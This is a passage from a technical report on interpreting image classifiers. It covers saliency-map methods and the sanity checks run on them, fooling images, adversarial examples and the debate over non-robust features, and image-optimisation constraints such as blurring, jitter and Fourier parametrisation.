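The gradient correctly predicts the effect of small changes. If x₁ rises to 2.1, the logit falls to 2 × 3.1 − 3 × 1.1 = 2.9. The deconvnet passes credit back through C, even though C was inactive for this input. Guided backpropagation discards the negative evidence from B and so assigns x₁ a positive value, although raising x₁ lowers the logit.

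A second class, "dog", has the logit 5A − B − 2C. Its gradient is (4, 6), quite different from the (−1, 5) for "cat", but guided backpropagation again lets only A through and gives (5, 5). Software usually rescales these maps for display, so (5, 5) and the (2, 2) for "cat" become the same picture. The deconvnet also gives (5, 5) for "dog", but it gives (−2, 6) for "cat", so it still distinguishes the classes in this small network, though it often fails to in a large one.

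### Attribution and input optimisation compared

Input optimisation needs only the model's weights, the mean image and any data used to build the prior. An attribution needs at least one example, and finding the nine strongest activations requires searching a whole collection. This difference matters when someone has a trained model but not its training data, which may be private or lost.

The results also differ in scope. A saliency map applies to one photograph and, strictly, only to small changes to it. Many maps can suggest a general pattern, but the reader has to infer it. The optimised image describes the class as a whole, but does little to explain why the network misclassified a particular photograph.

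Attribution depends on which examples the researcher picks. Even the nine images that activate a unit most strongly can all show the same facet of what it responds to. Suppose that a unit responds to close-ups of dog faces and, more weakly, to whole dogs in profile. Suppose also that there are 1,000 photographs of each kind, and that activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 10 for close-ups and 8 for profiles. The ninth-strongest close-up then has an activation of about 12.4. A profile would have to be more than four standard deviations above its mean to exceed that, and we should expect only about 0.006 such photographs in 1,000. All nine images are therefore almost certain to be faces, even though the unit responds to profiles 80 percent as strongly on average.

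Rarity has the same effect. If the two averages were equal but the collection held only 10 profiles, they would fill an average of 0.09 of the nine places. Sorting the photographs into groups first and taking the strongest from each group would help. Input optimisation has a similar problem, since each search ends at one peak, but its bias comes from the starting point and the heights of the peaks, not from how often each facet occurs in a collection.

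Ranking examples cannot reveal patterns that are absent from the data. Suppose that, for the linear classifier from the start of this report, the second entry of every example is half the first. The strongest examples are then all larger multiples of (2, 1). The second entry's negative contribution suggests that a smaller value would score higher, but there is no example to confirm this. Input optimisation finds (6, −8) directly, which shows how the classifier behaves on unusual inputs but little about how it handles ordinary ones.

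Finally, suppose that sheep nearly always stand on grass in the photographs. The strongest examples for a "sheep" unit will contain both, whichever one the unit responds to. An optimised image has an advantage here because it starts without either, so grass should appear only if adding it raises the activation. A good attribution can also separate the two, as it apparently did for the feature map that responded to grass, and so can covering the sheep and the grass in turn. All these methods can show that the network uses grass, but not whether grass is a legitimate part of the class. An optimised image may also show grass in a combination that never occurs in a photograph.

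### Maps that hardly depend on the network

All this assumes that an attribution reflects the network's decision. In 2018, two groups found that some of the best-looking methods barely did.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, began with a convolutional network that had random weights and so contained no information about any class. They proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation on such a network approximately returns the input image. For any patch of the image, each filter that responds positively to it points partly towards the patch and partly in a random direction. When many of these filters are added together, the random parts cancel and leave a copy of the patch. Guided backpropagation computes nearly this sum, because it uses only active filters and gives them only positive factors.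 The gradient multiplies the same filters by factors of both signs, so the copies of the patch also cancel and leave noise.

The deconvnet also gave noise in this simple network, because it includes the inactive filters. Once Nie and colleagues added max pooling, the pooling switches mostly selected active filters, and the deconvnet began to recover the image as well. Small filters also matter, because reconstructing a small patch takes far fewer filters than reconstructing a whole image. In one comparison, a network with 70,000 hidden units but no local filters gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

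Training makes the recovery partial, because the convolutional layers learn to respond to certain patches and ignore others. But Nie and colleagues argue that the selection of patches is much the same for every class. They tested this on VGG-16, a widely used ImageNet network. For each of 10,000 images, they chose two classes at random, computed a map for each and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. They also changed a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the other two stayed almost the same.

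*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two general tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer downwards, and compares the maps before and after. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels until it fits more than 95 percent of the training examples. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

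The tests used Inception v3, which was trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer's feature maps, weighted by their average gradients for the class. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps did change, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the digit.

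Two other methods, gradient times input and integrated gradients, gave mixed results. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input, and both methods multiply gradients by the image. After randomisation, the signs in these maps became unrelated to the original ones, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible. On handwritten digits the background is zero, so the product is zero there whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. People are likely to accept such pictures as explanations because they expect a good explanation to outline the object.

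These tests did not include the original deconvnet, but Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that it fails too. Most of the other methods they tried that replace the gradient with a modified backward rule also failed, including several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the logit among the units of each layer in turn. For one photograph, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

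They traced many of these failures to rules that multiply the signal by non-negative numbers at every layer. Suppose each layer turns the signals (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). Starting from (1, 0), the signal becomes (2, 1), (5, 4), (14, 13) and (41, 40). Starting from (0, 1), it ends at (40, 41). Although the starting signals don't overlap, their proportions are nearly equal after four layers. The class determines the starting signal at the top of the network, so in a deep network these rules erase most of its influence on the map. Ordinary gradients avoid this because their factors can be positive or negative. DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input, was the only modified rule in the study that passed, and it lets positive and negative contributions mix.

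### Replies to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the tests used unsuitable images. If a photograph contains one centred object, even a random network may respond mostly to that object, and the correct map for the trained network highlights it too. The two maps can then be similar even if the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the maps should differ. In one, each input combined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both pictures for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

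This is good evidence that guided backpropagation depends on training in some way, although it consists mainly of example pictures. It is consistent with Nie and colleagues, who had already found that trained convolutional layers filter out parts of the image. Here the baboon never mattered for any label, so the layers could learn to ignore it. A harder test would use a photograph with two relevant objects and compute a map for each class from the same network.

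Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised how the tests measure similarity. Several of them had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had an interest in the outcome. One of the similarity scores, SSIM, depends on how two maps vary together. Two maps of pure noise are unrelated, so they get a very low score, which counts as passing. The gradient is known to be noisy, so its good result may partly reflect the noise.

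They also pointed out that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In a network with bypass connections, randomising one layer can leave the logits strongly correlated with their original values. These arguments explain some similarity under partial randomisation, but not why guided backpropagation's maps stay the same when every weight is random.

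Binder and colleagues then scored the methods by blurring the highest-ranked regions and measuring how much the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient. They can do so despite the failed tests because, in a photograph with one main object, a map that recovers the patches the network responds to will mostly cover the pixels that matter, even if it would look the same for every class.

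But this kind of score can rank attribution methods differently depending on what replaces the deleted pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found this in *Back to the Baseline* with more than 15 methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and proved that even a linear model gives contradictory rankings. The earlier classifier shows why. At (2, 1), its score 3x₁ − 4x₂ is 2. Setting the first entry to zero lowers the score to −4, while setting the second to zero raises it to 6. If we instead add random noise between 0 and 1, disturbing the first entry raises the score to 3.5 on average and disturbing the second lowers it to 0. The entry that lowers the score when disturbed therefore depends on whether we use zeros or noise.

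Picard and colleagues also found that replacements which remove more information tend to produce images further from anything in the training data. To address this trade-off, they use input optimisation to search for an image that brings the activations in the last hidden layer to zero, and fill the deleted regions from that image.

### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the randomisation tests, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies one as a complementary diagnostic and cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues. *Playing the network backward* (2026) re-initialises all the convolutional and linear layers but drops SSIM for the reason Binder and colleagues gave. Passing such a test shows that a map depends on the weights, but doesn't show that it is correct.

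According to *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), the maps from the methods that failed represent the input information that the network used in its decision, and it is a mistake to read them as pixel scores. On this view, a deconvnet picture can still be informative about a hidden unit, as with the grass, but it shouldn't be used to measure how much each blade of grass contributed to a class.

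Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey 105 works and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation). They also cite a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so some of this disagreement will remain even if the methods improve. Other work in the survey shows that small manipulations can produce almost any map while hardly changing the prediction.

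They add that most attributions are not causal, in the sense that they do not predict what would happen if someone intervened on a feature in the world. The grey square in the Pomeranian photograph shows how the network responds when those pixels turn grey, but not how it would respond to a photograph of a dog that had turned its head. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. For an occlusion map, one of those assumptions is the choice of what replaces the covered pixels.

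## Unrecognisable images that classifiers label with confidence

Simonyan and colleagues' class images contained at least some recognisable parts of objects. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) also hoped for recognisable pictures, but most of their searches produced static or abstract patterns. The classifiers still assigned many of these to familiar classes with near certainty, and Nguyen and colleagues called them fooling images.

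### Three ways to make a fooling image

The searches used two trained networks, a version of AlexNet (Krizhevsky and colleagues' winning network from 2012) and LeNet (a small convolutional network for MNIST). The AlexNet version's top prediction was wrong for 42.6 percent of the validation photographs, and LeNet had an error rate of 0.94 percent.

Two of the three methods used evolutionary search instead of gradients. For each class, the program keeps the image with the highest softmax probability so far. In each round it randomly changes one of these images and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the stored image for any class where its probability is higher. The program needs only the network's outputs, not its weights.

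- The first method evolves the pixels directly. They start as random noise, and each change alters about a tenth of the values, a share that shrinks as the search goes on.
- The second evolves a small pattern-generating network, which takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. One change to this network can affect the whole picture. A sine unit produces repeated stripes, for example, and a bell-curve unit produces mirror symmetry.
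- The third is gradient ascent on the softmax probability, starting from the mean training image plus a little noise.

Pattern-generating networks can produce recognisable pictures. Users of a website called PicBreeder had already bred some by repeatedly picking the images they liked.

On MNIST, both kinds of evolution reached a median confidence of 99.99 percent within 200 generations. On ImageNet, evolving the pixels reached a median of only 21.6 percent after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1000 classes had an image at 99 percent or more. Evolving the pattern-generating networks reached a median of 88.1 percent after 5,000 generations, about the same as the 86.7 percent for photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. Gradient ascent produced mostly unrecognisable images at 99.99 percent confidence. Adding an L2 penalty like Simonyan and colleagues' made the images more recognisable,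 with an average confidence of 98.6 percent.

Such high confidence is weak evidence that an image resembles the class, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Multiplying the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example by five raises the leading class's probability from 67 to 99.3 percent. The network also has no output for "none of these", and the nearest equivalent is an even spread of probability over the classes.

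The evolved patterns still contained some features of their assigned classes. The image for "baseball" had red stitching on white, the one for "starfish" combined the blue of water with orange, and images classified as the digit 1 tended to contain vertical bars. Many ImageNet patterns repeated one element. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. This fits the earlier explanation of the scattered pieces of bell pepper.

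### Retraining with an extra class

A classifier with no way to reject an image can be given an extra class for that purpose. Nguyen and colleagues put the evolved patterns into the training set as such a class, trained a new network and ran the search again on it.

For MNIST they repeated this many times, adding 6,000 fooling images in the first round and 1,000 in each later one. The median confidence for new fooling images dropped to 73 percent for the fourth network and 76 percent for the seventh, but was back at 99.15 percent for the fifteenth, even though fooling images then made up about a quarter of the training set.

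Retraining helped much more on ImageNet. With 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the size of an ordinary class, the median confidence fell from 88.1 to 11.7 percent, and the error on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6 percent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images into the fooling class. It had apparently learned to detect the pattern generator's style, which is easy to distinguish from a photograph, rather than whatever makes an image unrecognisable. Because the new search used the same kind of generator, the result doesn't show how the retrained network would respond to evolved static or to images from gradient ascent.

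### The same search started at a photograph

A year earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had started a search at a real image. For an image x and a wrong class l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with all pixels of x + r between 0 and 1

Solving this exactly is hard, so they instead minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), where the loss is low when the network is confident of class l, and c sets how heavily the change r is penalised. This is input optimisation with a penalty on distance from an example. The result is an adversarial example, a real input changed slightly so that the classifier gives it a wrong label.

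They found an adversarial change for every image they tried, on every network. For 64 photographs and AlexNet, the average change per pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Random noise reduces accuracy far less. On MNIST, adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable but the classifier still got 51 percent of them right.

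Adversarial examples also transfer between networks to some extent. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, made adversarial examples for the first, and enlarged the changes to 0.1. The second network misclassified 43 percent of these examples, compared with 2.7 percent of images with random noise of the same size.

They suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that are extremely improbable but close to nearly every real image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. Yet they had also found adversarial examples for linear classifiers, which have no such pockets. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that many people still thought the flaw was specific to deep networks.

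### Why the search leaves the data manifold

The linear classifier from the start of this report shows that training can leave a classifier's scores undetermined on inputs unlike the real data. If the second entry of every real input is again half the first, the scores 3x₁ − 4x₂, x₁ and 2x₂ agree on all real inputs, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. But the inputs of length 10 that maximise these scores are (6, −8), (10, 0) and (0, 10) respectively, none of which resembles the data.

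Which of these classifiers we get depends on where training starts. Each step of gradient training adds a multiple of some input to the weights, and here every input points in the direction (2, 1), so training can only change the weights along that direction. Suppose the weights start at (2.2, −4.4), which is perpendicular to (2, 1). To give the score x₁ on real data, training adds (0.8, 0.4), and the weights end at (3, −4). The starting weights remain as a component that has no effect on the score of any real input but largely determines the optimised input. If the weights had started at zero, they would have ended at (0.8, 0.4), and the optimised input would have been realistic. A penalty on large weights during training would shrink the leftover component. Deep networks are more complicated, but they also start from random weights.

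The number of pixel values makes this worse. Suppose that a logit's gradient has an average size of 0.01 over the 150,528 values, and that we change each value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the logit. If the logit is linear over that distance, it rises by

150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15

With the other logits unchanged, this multiplies the odds of the class by about 3.3 million, so a class with a probability of one in a million rises to 77 percent. If we choose the directions at random, most of the contributions cancel, and with gradients all of size 0.01 the logit typically changes by only about 0.04. This is why random noise has so little effect, and why a search can greatly raise a logit without producing a recognisable image.

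Far more directions also lead away from the data manifold than along it. Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of the manifold's dimension for ImageNet was 43, whereas the input space has 150,528 dimensions. On average, a random direction in that space has only 0.03 percent of its squared length along a 43-dimensional surface. A trained network's gradient isn't random and should align better with real variation, but nothing keeps a search that follows the whole gradient near the data.

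Nguyen and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their fooling images. A classifier has to divide the whole input space, so the region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the part that real examples occupy. The classifier can therefore give the class a very high probability for an image that is deep inside that region but far from any photograph.

### Failed explanations or real features

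All this suggests that a fooling image fails to explain how the network classifies photographs, although it might be accurate. The search has reached inputs for which training did little to constrain the network's output, so the image may show by-products of training that play no part in classifying photographs. But the network may also use the same patterns in photographs, where people do not notice them.

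If a network's label for an image depends only on quirks left by its random starting weights, a network with different starting weights shouldn't give the image the same label. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On ImageNet, both networks gave an evolved pattern the same top label 64 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent by chance. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed about 20 percent of the time. But both networks in a pair gave at least 99 percent confidence for only 6 percent of the ImageNet patterns. Part of a typical pattern therefore seems to reflect something the networks share, while the extreme confidence comes largely from quirks of one network.

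People who know what to look for can also see features of the labelled class in many of the "unrecognisable" images made by pattern-generating networks. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), 200 people looked at 48 such images and chose between the classifier's label and a label from another of the images. They tended to choose the classifier's label for 45 of them. Choosing between two labels is much easier than naming an image unaided, and the images did not include evolved static.

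### Learning from photographs with the wrong labels

The best-known argument that invisible features can be real comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

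average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose two features each have an average of 0.5. If the adversary can shift the first by only 0.1, its worst-case average is 0.4, and it is robust. If the adversary can shift the second by 2, its worst-case average is −1.5. The second feature is useful but non-robust, because it predicts the class on ordinary images but a tiny change to the image can make it indicate the wrong class.

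To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. Train a standard classifier on photographs.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training photograph.
3. Change the photograph imperceptibly until the classifier assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the changed photograph with the target class, so that to a person the label looks simply wrong.
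5. Train a new classifier on these images only, and test it on unmodified photographs with their correct labels.

The targets were random in one version and fixed for each class in the other, so that every dog, for instance, had the target "frog". A new classifier that relied on visible content would then call real dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong. The table gives the percentage of test photographs classified correctly. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score 10 percent.

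| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Changed photographs, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Changed photographs, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The imperceptible changes must therefore contain information that also helps to classify ordinary photographs. If they had only exploited flaws in the first classifier, the second classifier would have learned nothing useful from them.

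Ilyas and colleagues concluded that a prior that makes an optimised image look natural can hide features the classifier uses. In their view, an explanation can't be both faithful and meaningful to people while the classifier relies on such features, so the remedy has to come in training. This is a serious objection to using constraints alone to make optimised images clearer. But their experiment used real photographs with tiny changes, and fooling images are very different from photographs. They established that classifiers can use features people can't see, but not that a given fooling image consists of them.

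### Replies to the experiment

Several researchers repeated and extended the experiment in the online journal *Distill*. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether robust features had leaked into the training data. With random targets, a robust feature starts out unrelated to the labels, but each small change to an image shifts it slightly towards the target, and a new classifier can learn from that shift. Goh trained a linear classifier using only features that were provably robust. It got 23.5 percent of CIFAR-10 right with random targets, so robust features explain part of the random-target result. With fixed targets it got 6.8 percent, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7 percent in the table, from fixed targets, is therefore much better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3 percent from random targets.

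*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images without the adversarial changes. A partly trained network misclassified 18,768 of the CIFAR-10 training photographs. Wallace trained a new network on only these photographs, unmodified and with the first network's wrong labels, and it classified 49.7 percent of the test set correctly. In another test, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a new network trained on those pictures and labels read real digits with 91 percent accuracy. Wallace concluded that the labels contain information about the first network, so the second network partly copies it.

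The clothing result is relevant to fooling images because it shows that a network's responses to inputs unlike its training data can contain much information about what it learned. However, that information was spread over a whole dataset and might not be visible in one picture.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial examples that raised the target class on one network while keeping ten similar networks on the correct class. Only 0.8 percent of these examples also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52 percent of those made by the ordinary method. When the targets were fixed, a classifier trained on Nakkiran's examples got only 2.5 percent of real photographs right. Contrary to the simplest version of Wallace's account, training a second network on labels that match the first network's answers is therefore not enough to make it copy the first.

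Nakkiran also built a dataset without any non-robust features in the ordinary sense. Each image was all black or all white, with slight noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier tolerated changes of 0.9 per pixel. When a deep network was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to alter its answer for almost every test image.

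In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, only that fixing bugs won't remove all adversarial examples. This claim is weaker than their paper's title suggests, but the fixed-target experiment supports it well.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly accept that both kinds exist and study how common each is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0 percent with random targets and 33.4 percent with fixed ones. They also measured how much each adversarial change affected four other networks with different random starts. When the search could change each pixel value by up to 3 levels out of 255, about 40 percent of the successful examples hardly affected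 the other networks, and Crawford and colleagues count these as bugs. At 8 levels, only 0.2 percent hardly affected them. Gradient searches that can change pixels more therefore mainly use features that networks share. A search for a class image can change pixels far more than this, but it also goes much further from the data, where networks with different starts may disagree more.

Useful features can also be specific to the conditions under which the data were collected. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-target version on five sets of medical images. On microscope images of tissue, the new classifier scored 59 percent, compared with 11 percent for guessing, though Goh's objection to random targets also applies here. Training that discourages non-robust features lowered the score on ordinary tissue images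 from 89 to 76 percent, but raised it from 25 to 46 percent on images with altered contrast, blur or compression. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether such features are real aspects of the world, given that they predict labels so well. The medical results suggest that a feature can be real in a dataset but carry little information about the disease or tissue.

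Non-robust features can also cause errors on unmodified photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard ImageNet network with one trained to resist adversarial changes. The standard network was wrong and the resistant one right on 4.3 percent of the validation photographs, and the reverse was true on 10 percent. Removing fine detail from the first group corrected 32 percent of the standard network's errors. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard network had misclassified every photograph in that group, so any disturbance could correct errors but not add them.

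In a more informative test, they moved the fine detail from misclassified photographs onto correctly classified ones, and the wrong label carried over in only 0.17 percent of cases. This detail apparently misleads the network only in combination with the rest of its original photograph. The effect of fine texture in an optimised image may likewise depend on the rest of the image, so it would be risky to treat a single patch as what the network uses to recognise a class.

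Researchers still don't agree on the mechanism. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks store more features than they have units, so the features overlap and interfere. Suppose a hundred features each overlap with a "dog" feature by 0.05. Activating each of them by 0.1 then activates "dog" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, even though nothing in the image is dog-like. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial changes, and that training against such changes reduced the overlap. For an ImageNet network they had only indirect evidence, because nobody can yet measure or control the overlap there directly. If they are right, the features in an unrecognisable image may all be real, but most would belong to things other than the target class.

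## The dumbbell with an arm attached: constraining the image by hand

Fooling images come from searches with little to keep the image close to real photographs. With a few hand-written constraints, the same kind of search can produce readable pictures, some of which point to faults in the classifier. In the best-known example, *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) at Google started from random noise and gradually changed it towards a class such as "banana". This worked poorly until they required the image to share some statistics with natural ones, such as the correlation between neighbouring pixels. Their pictures for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached.

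### What the arm suggests

As with the sheep and the grass, an arm should appear in an image optimised from noise only if arm-like pixels raise the "dumbbell" score, at least when a dumbbell is also present. Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that the network had failed to separate the dumbbell from what usually surrounds it, and guessed that its training photographs might never have included a dumbbell without an arm. If so, the arm is a spurious feature. But they did not report counting the arms in those photographs or testing the network on new ones.

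The pictures don't show how much the arm matters, because a search keeps any addition that raises the score, however slightly. A better test would use four versions of the same photograph, with and without the dumbbell and with and without the arm, and record the "dumbbell" logit for each. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | No arm | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| No dumbbell | 0 | 3 |
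| Dumbbell | 8 | 12 |

Here the arm adds 3 to the logit on its own and 4 when it holds a dumbbell, but the dumbbell adds much more. Whether the network would recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor depends on the other classes' logits. If "barbell" has a logit of 9 in that photograph, the network misclassifies the dumbbell. The arm might also raise "barbell" as much as "dumbbell", in which case it would not affect the choice between them. The test should therefore record all the logits.

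Editing a photograph can itself change the logits, so the researcher should also replace a piece of background as large as the arm and check that the logits barely change. To test the suggested cause, they could retrain the network with more photographs of dumbbells on their own and see whether the arm's effect shrinks.

### Why searches produce speckle

An unconstrained search mostly adds speckle and fine repeated patterns, and researchers only partly understand why. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, offer a tentative explanation based on the first layer of networks like AlexNet. On photographs, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest patterns only 5.4. For both to influence the second layer equally, the weights on the fine filters would have to be about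 17 times as large. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would be much larger for fine changes than for coarse ones.

According to *Feature Visualization*, another likely cause is that pooling layers and strided convolutions treat some pixel positions differently from their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

### Blurring and clipping

Yosinski and colleagues alternated between raising the activation and tidying the image. If a(x) is the activation and r is the tidying operation, each step is

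x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

With the L2 penalty, r simply fades the image a little. They added three other operations:

- Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which removes speckle. Repeated blurs add up, so four blurs of width 1 have the same effect as one of width 2.
- Clipping by size sets the faintest pixels to zero, for example the faintest half. Nearly every pixel has some effect on the activation, so without clipping the search covers the whole background with a faint pattern.
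- Clipping by contribution sets to zero the pixels that hardly affect the activation. It estimates a pixel's contribution as |Σ xₖgₖ|, where the sum runs over the three colours and g is the gradient.

A pixel with the colour values (4, −2, 1) and the gradient (0.5, 1, −0.1) has an estimated contribution of |2 − 2 − 0.1| = 0.1. Because the pixel is strongly coloured, clipping by size would probably keep it, whereas clipping by contribution would probably remove it. The estimate uses gradient times input, the attribution method described earlier, and is accurate only where the activation is roughly linear. Setting each pixel to zero in turn would give exact contributions, but for an image of 227 × 227 pixels it would take 51,529 runs of the network per step.

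Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked four after looking at the pictures. The combination they liked best used a very weak fade, a blur every fourth step, and no clipping. For most classes, they published four pictures they had selected as interpretable. The quality of the published images therefore depends partly on selection as well as on the method.

Some of their beetle images had coherent structure spanning more than 100 pixels. They took this as a sign that earlier constraints had been too weak and that the network does store information about whole objects. At least for beetles, the network had learned more of the overall shape than a weakly constrained search reveals. The scattered pieces of bell pepper in Simonyan and colleagues' image may likewise be partly due to weak constraints.

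### Total variation and pixel range

Blurring weakens the outlines of objects along with the speckle. Total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, allows some control over this. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used it to reconstruct photographs from their hidden activations. For an image x with rows i and columns j, the penalty is

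V(x) = Σ [ (x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))² ]^(β/2)

The exponent β determines how the penalty for a sharp edge compares with the penalty for a gradual change. Suppose that brightness rises by 10 along a row, either in one jump or in ten steps of 1. With β = 1, the penalty is 10 in both cases. With β = 2, it is 100 for the jump but still 10 for the gradual rise.

A value of 1 therefore allows sharp edges but also isolated bright spikes. These appeared at the pixels that the network samples most directly, because a spike there supplies a high value with little penalty. A value of 2 removed the spikes but made the image look washed out.

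Mahendran and Vedaldi's longer paper, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015), applied the same penalty to class images. Both papers also penalise each pixel's brightness raised to the sixth power. Doubling a pixel's brightness multiplies this penalty by 64, compared with four for the L2 penalty, so the sixth power discourages extreme pixels much more strongly. The longer paper adds an absolute limit on brightness, but the limit alone wasn't enough because pixels tended to cluster near it.

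### Random shifts and rotations

Mahendran and Vedaldi also adopted a trick from Mordvintsev and colleagues, called jitter. Before each step, the program shifts the image by a random number of pixels, so the search maximises an average:

average over τ of S_c(shift(x, τ))

where S_c is the class logit and τ is the random shift. The program doesn't compute the average, but draws one new shift at each step. On AlexNet's "tree frog" class, this gave larger and crisper structures.

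We can see why with a classifier that adds up only the first and third pixels in a row of four, as a layer with a stride might. Without shifts, a spiky input (1, 0, 1, 0) scores 2, while an even input with the same total squared size, 0.71 at every pixel, scores 1.41. If half the steps shift the row by one pixel, the spiky input scores 0 on those steps and averages 1, while the even one still scores 1.41, so the search now favours the even input.

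*Feature Visualization* extends the idea to other changes. At each step, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. These changes suppress patterns that raise the score at only one size or angle.

### Describing the image as waves

The Fourier form, which describes an image as a sum of waves from coarse to fine, reduces speckle in another way. The search adjusts a number z for each wave, and the image is

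x = F⁻¹(w · z)

where F⁻¹ adds the waves together and w is a fixed factor for each wave, larger for coarse waves than for fine ones. The factor enters twice. It scales the gradient with respect to z, and it scales the resulting change again when z becomes an image. With plain gradient steps, a wave with a factor of 0.1 therefore changes only a hundredth as fast as a wave with a factor of 1, if the logit is equally sensitive to both. *Feature Visualization* also separates the colours, because the red, green and blue values of natural images tend to rise and fall together.

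Unlike a penalty, the Fourier form leaves the scores of all images unchanged. Fine patterns can still form if the gradient keeps pointing towards them, but they take longer. The images in *Feature Visualization* took 2560 steps, and the article reports that longer searches keep improving the score, so the choice of when to stop is partly a constraint too. It leaves open whether the Fourier form only speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks.

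The slowdown isn't enough in larger networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) made a Fourier-form image for every ImageNet class on a vision transformer. On average, the images had far more of their energy in fine waves than photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as LeNet and VGG.

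### MACO: fixing how strong each wave is

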